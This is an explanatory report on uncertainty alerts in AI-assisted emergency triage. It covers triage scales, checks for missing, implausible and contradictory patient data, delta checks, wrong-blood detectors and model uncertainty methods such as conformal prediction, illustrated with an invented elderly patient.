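# Uncertainty alerts in AI-assisted patient triage

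## Triage and the kinds of unclear patient data

Triage is the rapid sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does it soon after the patient arrives, using a short history, a brief examination and vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level). The result determines who goes straight to a treatment room and who waits. Some hospitals have added software that uses the same limited information to predict how ill the patient is likely to be. This information is often incomplete and sometimes wrong.

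An uncertainty alert is a message to staff that a patient's data, or the software's prediction, may be unreliable, whereas a risk alert warns that the patient may be very ill. Staff would presumably want to know when a prediction is unreliable, but it is less clear whether knowing improves their decisions. Every alert takes time and attention, and referring the hardest patients back to a busy nurse does not make those patients easier to assess.

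### Five levels and two kinds of error

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which gives each patient an acuity level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse follows four steps in order. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs, is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource (blood tests, imaging, intravenous drugs) the patient will use before a clinician can decide on admission or discharge. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen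 saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level and perhaps assign a more urgent one.

The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to how long the patient can wait for care. The ESI sets no waiting times. It also leaves a lot to judgement, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses chose the right level only 59% of the time.

A nurse under-triages a patient by assigning a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and over-triages by assigning a more urgent one. How much under-triage delays care depends on the condition. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Under-triage was associated with a 2.4-minute delay in ordering a scan for bleeding around the brain and an 8.9-minute delay for a tear in the aorta.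 For one severe type of heart attack, there was no significant delay in ordering the first tests, probably because departments record a heart tracing quickly in these patients whatever their level. Over-triage harms sicker patients by taking up the beds and staff they are waiting for.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared assigned triage levels with what patients went on to need in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. They counted 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. Because they judged triage decisions by what happened afterwards, some of the "errors" are patients who got worse after triage. The hospitals also used the version of the scale before the current one.

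That study also gives figures for three measures that apply to every kind of alert. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches. Of the patients who turned out to need a critical intervention, nurses had put 65.9% in level 1 or 2. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly leaves alone, here 83.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that turn out to be right. Sax and colleagues print 3.3 for this, which does not fit their own counts. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 at about 963,000 visits. For the sensitivity and specificity to hold, about 164,000 visits must have involved a critical need, and nurses placed about 108,000 of those in the top two levels, which makes the positive predictive value about 11%. Roughly eight of every nine patients in the top two levels therefore did not need a critical intervention. This is mostly because only about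 3% of all visits involved such a need, so even a modest rate of false positives among the other 97% produces far more false positives than true ones. The same effect applies to an alert for a rare data fault.

### What the software takes in and gives out

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three emergency departments in one US health system have put into use. (Some of the team work at Danaher, a diagnostics company.) The tool takes in age, sex, how the patient arrived, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, the main complaint and current medical problems. It then computes three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or go to intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. If either of the first two passes a threshold,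 the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and can enter a different level.

The three probabilities describe the patient's risk, but they are a poor guide to whether the prediction is sound. A model can give a 2% chance of intensive care because the patient is well or because somebody mistyped the blood pressure.

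Published evaluations mostly concern risk too. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. In the four they could pool for critical outcomes in adults, the area under the curve was 0.874, meaning that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 87% of the time. This is good ranking, but a nurse cannot use it to judge whether to believe the score of the patient in front of her. Ashour and El-Banna found the studies weak on the checks that would help, such as testing at other hospitals.

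### Five problems in one invented patient

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman, who will reappear in later sections, comes in because she "feels weak". The monitor shows a pulse of 46, but the nurse counts 92 by hand. The clip on her finger reads an oxygen saturation of 84%, but its trace, the wave that should rise and fall with each heartbeat, is poor. Nobody has taken her temperature.

The woman's temperature is a missing value. Missing values are hard to interpret because they can arise for opposite reasons. The ESI lets nurses skip vital signs for a patient who plainly needs immediate treatment, but a hurried nurse may also skip them for someone who looks fine. The Emergency Nurses Association considers the second patient at risk of under-triage. In this woman, a fever would suggest infection, but without a reading neither the nurse nor the model has that evidence.

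The saturation of 84% is implausible but not impossible, as 184% would be. Many sick people do have a saturation of 84%. This reading is doubtful because of the trace behind it, and that clue is lost if the record keeps only the number. The reading could affect her triage level, because the Emergency Nurses Association lists a saturation below 90% among its examples of level 1, provided that it is abnormal for the patient and comes with other signs of respiratory trouble. If the clip has only slipped, her lungs may be fine.

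Two of the values contradict each other. Either pulse reading is plausible for a 74-year-old, but they cannot both be right for the same moment. Since 46 is exactly half of 92, the monitor may have registered only every other beat, or her heart rate may have changed between the two measurements. The ESI's list of high-risk vital signs does not settle the triage level, because its only limit for an adult's pulse is an upper one of 100, which neither reading exceeds. The decision therefore requires judgement. A severely slow pulse is another of the level 1 examples, and the Emergency Nurses Association describes an alert, dizzy, elderly patient whose pulse of 32 puts her in level 1 however well she looks. Whether a pulse of 46 also belongs in level 1 depends on the rest of the patient's clinical presentation.

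Suppose the nurse now sorts all of this out and finds a pulse of 92, a saturation of 96% on a clean trace and a normal temperature. The record is clear but still fits many conditions. Weakness is a nonspecific complaint, which means it points to no particular organ or disease. *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* cites earlier studies in which 30-day mortality among patients with such complaints reached 6% to 13%, and the complaints had causes ranging from a lack of social support to acute life-threatening disease. A systematic review, *Nonspecific complaints in the emergency department*, found with high certainty that more of these patients die in hospital, and with moderate certainty that staff under-triage them. Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014) note in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* that older people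 can have normal vital signs even when they are seriously ill. A pulse of 92 is also less reassuring in a woman who takes beta blockers, drugs that keep the heart from speeding up.

The last problem is a patient unlike those the model learned from, which the record alone cannot reveal. It depends on the patient and the model together, so the same woman can resemble one model's training cases and differ from another's. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a model that locates organs in scans and is given a scan of a person whose organs are the mirror image of the usual arrangement. More ordinary causes matter more in triage. A model may move to a hospital where the typical range of a measurement differs, or its training records may include few old people. People over 65 make more than 15% of US emergency visits, so ordinary US training records should include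 many patients like this one. The ordinary triage scales have a similar weakness. *The role of vital signs in predicting mortality risk in elderly patients* points out that their developers mainly had younger or general adult populations in mind.

### Lack of evidence, conflict of evidence, and what can be reduced

De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, review two ways of dividing up uncertainty. One separates vacuity, the absence of evidence for an answer (as with the missing temperature), from dissonance, where pieces of evidence conflict (as with the two pulses). De Jong and colleagues think clinicians may find this division easier to interpret than the usual one, though researchers have explored it much less.

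The usual distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited training examples, because patients with identical inputs go on to have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has learned the relationship between inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and it shrinks with more examples or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore often called "irreducible" and epistemic uncertainty "reducible".

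Calling aleatoric uncertainty irreducible is misleading at the bedside, because it is irreducible only if the inputs stay the same. If a patient's temperature is missing, training the model on more records cannot make up for it, but a nurse can take the temperature in a minute. De Jong and colleagues similarly argue that when the uncertainty lies in a heart tracing itself, a second clinician who reads the same tracing should in theory do no better, and that the sensible step is to take a new recording or get other information.

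| Problem | Lack or conflict of evidence | Would a better model help? | What could help at the bedside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Lack | Little, with the same inputs | Take the measurement |
| Implausible value | Lack, once staff discard the value | Sometimes, if it can recognise the fault | Check the sensor and repeat |
| Contradictory values | Conflict | Sometimes, if one source is known to fail | Repeat both measurements |
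| Clear record, several conditions | Either | Little, with the same inputs | New tests, more history, time |
| Unfamiliar patient | Lack of similar cases | Yes, with relevant training data | A clinician who knows such cases |

A false value that nobody questions fits none of the rows, and it may not create any uncertainty in the model. If someone enters the 84% as fact, the model may become more confident about this woman when it should not.

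De Jong and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reliably distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty when the task is to choose among categories. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and when aleatoric uncertainty is high, the methods fail to detect epistemic uncertainty. These estimates are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing whether an alert should recommend a repeat measurement or a senior colleague's opinion. Advice about a particular measurement has to come from another source, usually a direct check of the data, such as a test for an empty temperature field.

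### Four forms of alert

The simplest alert is a request to check data. For the invented patient, it could list the two pulse readings, the doubtful oxygen trace and the missing temperature, and prompt staff to take new measurements. It can appear before the model makes a prediction. It doesn't help once the record has no errors or gaps and weakness is still her only complaint.

A stated confidence accompanies the prediction, as a percentage, a range or a short list of possible triage levels. Readers can easily misinterpret it because "confidence" can refer to two different quantities. Kompa and colleagues illustrate the difference with heart disease. They drew 1,000 resampled versions of one dataset, trained a simple model on each, and measured how much the predicted risk varied for two patients. The average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage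 points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, whom they would flag as needing more information. The percentage expresses how likely the disease is, and the standard deviation shows how much that percentage depends on which records happened to be in the training data.

A percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Calibration is an average over a group, so a model can be calibrated across all patients and still understate the risk for elderly women who feel weak. Ashour and El-Banna found that poor reporting of calibration was one of the main faults in the prediction studies.

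In an announced abstention, the software gives no recommendation for a patient and notifies the nurse that it has abstained. Without that notice, the screen would look the same as when the software has nothing to report. Kompa and colleagues favour a softer version, in which staff can still see the model's output but the system flags it for human review. When they wrote, four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

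The last form is a notice that the nurse's triage level differs from the model's, as when she has entered level 3 and the model recommends level 2. She has to enter her level before she sees the recommendation. The notice needs no estimate of uncertainty, since the two levels can differ even when the nurse is sure and the model's confidence is high. It can't catch a mistake they share. If the nurse and the model both treat the 84% as accurate, they will agree and no notice will appear.

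Any of these alerts can also change how staff behave when no alert appears. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The invented patient's record contains a contradiction only because a nurse counted the pulse by hand. If she had trusted the absence of an alert and skipped the count, the record would show only the pulse of 46 and no contradiction.

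## How software finds missing, implausible and contradictory data

A data check can compare only values that a person or device has recorded. The software looks for empty fields, then values outside set limits, then fields that disagree with each other, and then sharp changes from the patient's earlier results. If it can read free text, it also looks for conflicts between the notes and the numbers. Fixed rules can do most of this, and machine learning is useful mainly for detecting swapped blood samples and reading notes. None of these checks tests whether the patient resembles those in the model's training records. Systems such as COMPOSER, a sepsis model covered later, do that.

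The table shows how all five checks apply to the invented patient, with two details added to her case. A clinic measured her potassium at 4.0 mmol/L four days ago, and today's result is 4.6. The nurse has also typed "warm to touch, pulse 92 by hand" in the notes.

| Check | What the software finds | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No temperature | "Temperature not recorded" |
| Range | Saturation 84% and monitor pulse 46, both possible but unusual | "Confirm saturation and pulse" |
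| Agreement between fields | Monitor pulse 46, counted pulse 92 | "Pulse readings disagree" |
| Change from earlier results | Potassium up 15% in four days | Depends on the laboratory's limit |
| Notes against fields | "Warm to touch", but no temperature | "Note suggests fever; no temperature on record" |

### Empty fields and fixed limits

A completeness check reports which required fields are empty. It has to run before the software fills any gaps. Many prediction models cannot accept an empty field, so the software substitutes a typical value, such as 37.0 °C for a missing temperature, and the record then looks complete. The check also doesn't detect why a field is empty, so the alert is the same whatever the nurse's reason for skipping the temperature.

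Range checks use two kinds of limit. The software can reject impossible values, such as a temperature of 370 where someone has left out the decimal point, and can prompt the user to confirm values that are possible but unusual. If the hospital sets its lower confirmation limits at 90% for saturation and 50 for pulse, this woman's saturation of 84% and pulse of 46 both trigger a prompt.

A plausible wrong value passes every range check, because the check compares the reading with what is possible in people generally, not with this patient's true value. If the clip had read 95% on a woman whose real saturation was 84%, no limit would have caught it. Tighter limits mostly add alerts about patients whose unusual readings are correct.

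Respiratory rate is especially prone to this kind of error. Most triage systems include it, but nurses typically count it by hand, unlike the other vital signs, and few studies have examined how well observers agree (Brodersen, Hallas and Brabrand, 2015, *Respiratory rate*). A nurse who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record only multiples of four, such as 16, 20 or 24, so the recorded rates will cluster on those values in a department where everyone does this. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute, just above the Emergency Severity Index's limit of 20, takes five or six breaths in 15 seconds, so the record will show 20 or 24 depending on when the nurse starts counting.

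Finding such errors requires a second measurement, because an estimated breathing rate of 18 in a patient who is breathing 26 times a minute looks normal in the record. *A review of the literature on the accuracy, strengths, and limitations* of ways to measure breathing describes how Lovett and colleagues took second measurements for 159 consecutive emergency patients. Trained assistants watched and listened to each patient's breathing for a full minute, and their count was the standard for judging the triage nurse's figure and a monitor's. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, a study of family doctors who saw acutely ill adults, the doctors identified 86% of the patients who were breathing 22 or more times a minute when they counted, but 43% when they estimated the rate by eye. The groups were small (the 95% confidence intervals run from 57% to 98% and from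 23% to 66%), and the doctors were not triage nurses.

The opposite mistake is to treat a true value as an error. Suppose the woman's potassium comes back as 7.9. Red blood cells that burst while the sample is being drawn release potassium, so the result may well be false. But a true potassium of 7.9 can stop the heart, and it would explain both her weakness and her pulse of 46. If software deletes the value as an outlier and substitutes a normal one, it removes the most important finding in her record, and the model may give her a low risk. If developers also delete extreme values from the training records, the model learns little about the sickest patients. Under the Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, laboratory software should not release a critical result automatically; a person validates it and reports it to the clinician immediately. Triage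 software could likewise keep the extreme value on the screen and mark it as unconfirmed.

### Fields that should agree

Some fields have a fixed relationship. For instance, the lower blood pressure figure can't exceed the upper one, so if it does in the record, someone has probably swapped them. Other fields hold two measurements of the same thing, like this woman's two pulse readings. A rule can compare these only if the record keeps both, with their sources and times. If the form has a single pulse field, the second entry overwrites the first and the contradiction disappears. The rule needs a tolerance, because two careful counts often differ by a few beats, and a time window, because readings taken ten minutes apart can both be right. A better rule would also detect that one reading is exactly half the other and suggest checking the monitor.

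Comparing the complaint with the vital signs is less reliable. A patient who says she cannot breathe but has a respiratory rate of 12 and an oxygen saturation of 99% should be reassessed, although both the complaint and the numbers may be accurate. The invented patient's complaint, "feels weak", is compatible with almost any vital signs, so the check flags nothing. It is therefore least useful for patients with nonspecific complaints, whom staff already tend to under-triage.

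A statistical model can also measure how consistent the results of two different tests are. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes work by Strylewicz and Doctor on glucose and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous few months. They planted errors in half of the samples taken at one visit in a diabetes trial. Their model distinguished altered samples from unaltered ones with an area under the curve of 0.79, against at most 0.73 for laboratory experts. Neither figure is high, and because half the samples were altered, the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a real laboratory, where errors are rare.

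### The delta check

Laboratories have used the delta check to flag inconsistent results since the 1970s. It subtracts a patient's previous result from the new one and holds the new one for manual review if the difference exceeds a limit. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) traces the check to a 1974 proposal by Nosanchuk and Gottman for finding misidentified specimens. According to the Croatian guidance *Post-analytical laboratory work*, an alert means either that the patient's condition has changed or that something is wrong with the sample.

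The difficulty is in choosing the limit, because two results from a perfectly stable patient will also differ a little. Part of the difference is analytical variation (CVa), the scatter that appears when a laboratory measures the same material repeatedly. The rest is within-person variation (CVi), the natural fluctuation of a person's level around its usual value. Both are coefficients of variation, meaning standard deviations written as percentages of the mean. The reference change value (RCV) combines them in a formula that *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* credits to Harris and Yasaka:

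RCV = z × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

The last term is the spread of a single result. The √2 is needed because the check compares two results, each with its own spread, so the variance of their difference is twice that of one result. The multiplier z determines how often chance alone produces an alert. At 1.96, about 5% of pairs of results from stable people exceed the limit, and at 2.58 about 1% do.

For potassium, Hong and colleagues used a CVa of 1.4%, from a year of quality-control measurements, and a CVi of 4.6%, from a published database. The square root of the sum of their squares is 4.81%, and multiplying that by √2 and by a z of 1.96 gives a limit of 13.3%. The invented patient's earlier potassium was 4.0 mmol/L, so the limit allows a change of about 0.53 mmol/L in either direction, and her rise of 0.6 triggers an alert. With a z of 2.58, the limit is about 17.5%, or 0.70 mmol/L, and there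 is no alert. The rule already in use at Hong and colleagues' hospital allowed a change of 1.2 mmol/L in inpatients, so it wouldn't have flagged her either.

These choices greatly affect workload. In potassium results from inpatients, the hospital's existing rule flagged 1.8% of pairs, the 13.3% limit flagged 18.0%, and the 17.5% limit flagged 9.3%. The last two figures are far above the 5% and 1% that the formula predicts, probably because inpatients are not in a stable condition. Ignoring pairs in which both results were normal cut the 9.3% to 5.2%, but this change can also hide errors. The invented patient's 4.0 and 4.6 are both normal, so the modified rule would give no alert even if today's tube contained someone else's blood. Hong and colleagues counted the alerts each rule produced but not the errors it found, so their figures can't show whether the extra alerts were worth having.

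Laboratories can also calculate these limits from their own records. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) set them at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences between patients' consecutive results. Such limits flag about a tenth of the pairs used to set them, regardless of how many contain errors.

The reference change value depends on whose variation is used to calculate it. In *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*, Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues (2026) took weekly samples for 12 weeks from 26 healthy people and 18 stable patients on haemodialysis. They analysed the samples on a blood gas analyser, a type of machine that can also be used at the bedside. Within-person variation in potassium was 4.0% in the healthy group and 6.8% in the dialysis group. With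 the analytical variation they report for each group (3.6% and 3.3%), the 95% limits are about 15% and 21%. A limit calculated from healthy volunteers would produce too many alerts in dialysis patients. The 21% figure is rough, because the dialysis patients differed so much from one another that Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues advise against using the group's average.

The time between tests also matters. Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020), in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*, warn that variation measured from week to week may not apply to a patient whose tests are three months apart. Many laboratories avoid this problem by comparing only recent results. Ford (2015), in an article on delta checks in US practice, reports that most of the laboratories in one large study looked back no more than five to seven days. The delta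 check is therefore useful mainly for inpatients, since many people who come to an emergency department from home have no earlier result recent enough to compare.

### What delta-check alerts turn out to be

In the large study, *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), 49 laboratories each recorded up to 100 testing episodes in which at least one delta check had produced an alert, along with what staff did and what they found. Of 4,505 episodes, 12 involved a mislabelled specimen, the fault that delta checks were invented to find. The positive predictive value for that fault was therefore 0.3%, or about one in 375 episodes. For testing problems of any kind, including contamination, clotting and interference from substances in the sample, it was about 5%.

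Most of the remaining episodes had a cause in the patient. Staff attributed 1,472 (33%) to physiological change and others to treatment or transfusion. The printed counts and percentages disagree for those last two causes, so the total share with a cause in the patient is about 62% by the percentages and 81% by the counts, assuming no episode had two causes. By either figure, a delta-check alert is far more likely to be caused by a change in the patient than by a bad sample. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that barcodes and automation have made mix-ups rarer, and that the check now seems more useful for noticing clinical change. It has therefore become more like a risk alert in triage than an uncertainty alert.

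The 0.3% may be somewhat too low. Ford reports that staff evaluated only slightly more than 75% of the episodes, so some mislabelled tubes may have been missed in the rest. The study also examined only cases that triggered alerts, so it cannot show how many mislabelled tubes triggered none. Staff found a testing problem in 14% of the potassium alerts they investigated, compared with 2.5% of those for creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

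The earlier specimen was the source of 23.8% of the testing problems, yet staff checked the current specimen 36 times more often. Software that automatically treats the newer of two conflicting results as the wrong one would make the same mistake. If the invented patient's potassium of 4.0 came from a mislabelled tube four days ago, today's 4.6 is the correct value.

### Blood from the wrong patient

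Laboratories use the term "wrong blood in tube" for a sample that contains one patient's blood under another patient's name. A single test often misses this error because two people can have the same potassium level. Machine-learning detectors therefore compare changes in many tests at once. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, trained a detector on full blood counts from a German hospital. They paired each sample with the patient's previous one and created artificial errors by swapping samples between patients on the same ward within 24 hours. The average size of red cells and the variation in that size were consistently among the most informative measurements. Both change little within one person but differ from person to person.

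About 94% of the detector's alerts were right on data in which about half the pairs were swaps. Real errors are much rarer. When Sürmeli and colleagues recalculated for an assumed error rate of 0.5%, with the detector set to catch 80% of errors, the positive predictive value fell to about 17%. In 10,000 samples, that means 40 true alerts and roughly 190 false ones. The real error rate may be even lower. In *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), a Clinical Chemistry podcast about a similar detector for children, Brendan Graham of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia cites earlier estimates of about 1 in 3,500. At that rate, and with the same false positive rate, the German detector would give more than 80 false alerts for each true one.

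*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) reports a test on real errors. For 22 weeks, a public hospital laboratory ran the paper's detector on 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the usual checks. Each week, staff tested the five most suspicious samples for blood group and other inherited red-cell markers. Of these 110 samples, 12 contained the wrong patient's blood, which the usual checks had missed. This positive predictive value of 10.9% is much better than the 0.3% for delta checks, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the laboratory examined only the top five samples each week. It didn't test the remaining 38,000 or so samples, and the number of missed errors is therefore unknown. A fixed weekly quota can keep the work manageable.

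Whether 10.9% is good enough depends on who receives the alert. Clinicians told Graham and his colleagues that such an alert would have to be right about 20% of the time. A laboratory can probably tolerate a lower figure if it only has to test five stored samples a week, whereas a false alert on a ward may mean drawing blood from a child again. Graham says the team's detector reached 20% with few or no missed errors, but this was on simulated swaps. Real records provide some indirect evidence. After the hospital began scanning barcodes on patients and tubes at the bedside, the detector flagged clearly fewer samples, as it should if many of the flagged samples were real errors.

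Errors are hard to confirm in all of these studies. Sürmeli and colleagues explain that laboratories can rarely prove a mix-up in routine work because the earlier sample is often gone and the patient's other tubes may hold the right blood. Contamination with fluid from a drip is also hard to confirm. According to *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, the fluid dilutes the sample, so all the counts fall together and then return towards normal in the next properly drawn sample. That pattern is easy to recognise afterwards, but during triage there is no next sample yet, and a low red-cell count could equally mean that the patient is bleeding.

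### Notes that conflict with the record

Free text often contains details that structured fields lack, and until recently software could make little use of them. *EHRCon* (2024) introduced a dataset for testing whether clinical notes agree with the tables in the same hospital record, and a method, CheckEHR, that compares them using a large language model. In one example, a note gives a heart rate of 167 on 2 February, while the table gives the same rate on 6 February. A range check would flag the rate but not the conflicting dates. The date matters in triage because a heart rate of 167 now is an emergency, while one from four days ago may not be.

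*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) distinguishes statements in the note that the table contradicts from clear statements in the note for which the table has no relevant information. The language model has to give a clinical reason for its verdict and, where the table contains evidence, the row number. In the invented patient's record, "pulse 92 by hand" agrees with the counted pulse, but it would contradict a table that held only the monitor's 46. "Warm to touch" is the second kind of inconsistency, because the table has no temperature. An alert should also distinguish the two kinds. If it called the missing temperature a "conflict", the nurse might search for a wrong entry instead of taking the patient's temperature. The row number is useful because language models can misread a note, and the nurse can check the cited entry in a few seconds.

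## How a model estimates its own uncertainty and decides when to withhold an answer

A record can pass every data check and still give a model little basis for a prediction. Kompa and colleagues argue that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know" for such a patient. A doctor who meets an unusual case asks a colleague or orders another test, but many medical models return a prediction for everyone. They compare this to a hurricane forecast that gives a single point of landfall with no range, which would make it very hard to prepare. If a model could abstain, someone would look at the patient again or collect more data, and staff would gradually learn when to accept its predictions.

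Withholding an answer helps only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high for the patients it gets wrong, and whoever takes over does better with those patients than the model would have. Kompa and colleagues survey many methods of estimating uncertainty but do not test whether clinicians do better on the cases where a model abstains.

### Probability, spread and distance

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the predicted probability itself. Kompa and colleagues treat values near 0 or 100% as high confidence and values near 50% as low. If the model is calibrated, the probability reflects the uncertainty that remains when a record is clear but fits several conditions. But it does not reveal a bad input. If the software fills in the hypothetical patient's missing temperature, the model calculates the same risk as it would if a nurse had measured that value.

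Another approach is to make the prediction with several slightly different models and measure the spread, as Kompa and colleagues did for their two heart disease patients. They varied the training records, whereas the developer of an ensemble usually trains several networks on the same records but starts each from different random values.

Dropout sampling produces a similar spread from one trained network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, makes a prediction, and repeats this with a new selection each time. This avoids training several networks, but taking fifty samples requires running the network fifty times for each patient. Kompa and colleagues consider both methods easy to add to existing networks, and cite a benchmark in which they gave good estimates on data unlike the training data. The networks can still all give the same wrong answer,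 for example when the records used to train them include few old people.

Distance from the training data is a more direct test for an unfamiliar patient. Kompa and colleagues illustrate it with the prediction interval from ordinary linear regression, whose width is proportional to

√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / ((n − 1)s²))

Here x is the new patient's value, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation in n training records. The last term grows as the patient gets further from the average, but this may widen the interval only slightly. With 100 training patients of mean age 45 and a standard deviation of 20 years, the interval for a 95-year-old is only about 3% wider than for a 45-year-old. The formula assumes that the same straight line holds at both ages, but that is what is in doubt. Gaussian processes, a more flexible method, measure how similar the new patient is to each training case,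 but they become very slow on large datasets.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) describes two reasons to reject a case. "Ambiguity" rejection is for a case that lies between two classes, and "distance" rejection is for one that lies far from both. A model can assign a patient who is far from both classes to one of them with 99% probability, so checking the probability alone would miss the problem.

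| Problem | Calibrated probability | Spread across models | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Only if the model receives the gap as an input | Only if the model receives the gap as an input | If such gaps are an input and were rare in training |
| Implausible value | No | Sometimes, if such values were rare in training | If the value or the combination was rare |
| Contradictory values | Seldom | Sometimes, if both values are inputs | If both values are inputs and normally agree |
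| Clear record, several conditions | Yes | No, given enough similar cases | No |
| Unfamiliar patient | No | Often | Yes, if the difference shows in the inputs |

All three estimates can miss the doubtful saturation of 84%. Many sick patients in the training records really had a saturation of 84%, so the value is close to the training data and does not by itself make the networks' predictions differ.

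A developer can also build some of the data checks into the confidence score. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for emergency triage. One part of the model predicts the acuity level from the structured fields and another predicts it from the text. The reliability of the structured data is the share of fields that contain a value, with more weight on the fields that matter most for the prediction. The reliability of the text depends on its length and on how certain the text-based prediction is. The model also measures how far the two predictions disagree, from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). It combines these measures with the gap between the two most likely levels to produce a score between 0 and 1, and defers the patient to staff if the score is below a threshold.

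Part of the score is vacuity, the measure of lack of evidence described earlier. Vacuity is the number of possible levels divided by the sum of that number and the total evidence. With five levels and no evidence, it is 5/5, or complete uncertainty. With 45 units of evidence, it is 5/50, or 0.1. Qiang and colleagues cite work that found measures of this kind may not reliably identify wrong predictions.

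For the invented patient, the missing temperature would lower the score, and a conflict between the monitor's pulse and the nurse's note might lower it too. The false saturation reading would not lower the reliability of the structured data, because that measure depends only on whether fields are filled.

### Conformal prediction

None of these estimates shows by itself how much uncertainty should make the software abstain. Conformal prediction sets a cut-off using past patients. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which has four steps:

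1. Set aside n calibration patients whose outcomes are known and whom the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible label would have, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the one from step 3.

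Suppose there are 19 calibration patients, the possible outcomes are "admit" and "discharge", and the hospital wants 90% coverage, meaning the set should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. The cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.60, the software keeps any outcome with a probability of at least 40%. It keeps only "admit" for a patient with an 85% chance of admission, but it keeps both outcomes for the invented patient, who has 55% for "admit" and 45% for "discharge". A set that contains every possible outcome rules nothing out, so the software should display it as "don't know".

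If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the score for her true outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. In 18 of those 20 positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains her true outcome 90% of the time. This holds however good the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets to reach the same coverage.

A better model may instead produce an empty set. If the 18th smallest score were 0.30, an outcome would need a probability of at least 70% to be included, so probabilities of 55% and 45% would leave the set empty. Kompa and colleagues also count this as abstention. Staff should get the same request for review whether the set is empty or contains both outcomes. With more than two labels, a set such as "Level 2 or 3" can be more helpful because it shows the nurse which decision is left. De Jong and colleagues think clinicians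 may find such sets easier to interpret than other uncertainty estimates.

A system can have high coverage without being useful. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applies the method to recordings of electrical activity in the womb. Coverage was close to the 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes, preterm and term birth. Those sets always include the correct outcome, so all the errors were among the 27.3% that gave a single answer. If coverage was exactly 90%, about 37% of the single answers were wrong. A doctor who saw one of them labelled "90% coverage" would probably trust it far too much.

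A hospital is likely to review the patients with large prediction sets and leave the others alone. The original 90% coverage is not guaranteed for patients with small sets, so *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) proposes a second calibration just for them.

*Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, a review by Vazquez and Facelli (2022), found that clinical use of the method was limited. It identified 14 papers, one of which used the records of 6,387 hospital patients with severe abdominal pain to choose among nine possible conditions. Most of the studies had no input from practising clinicians.

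### Limits of the coverage guarantee

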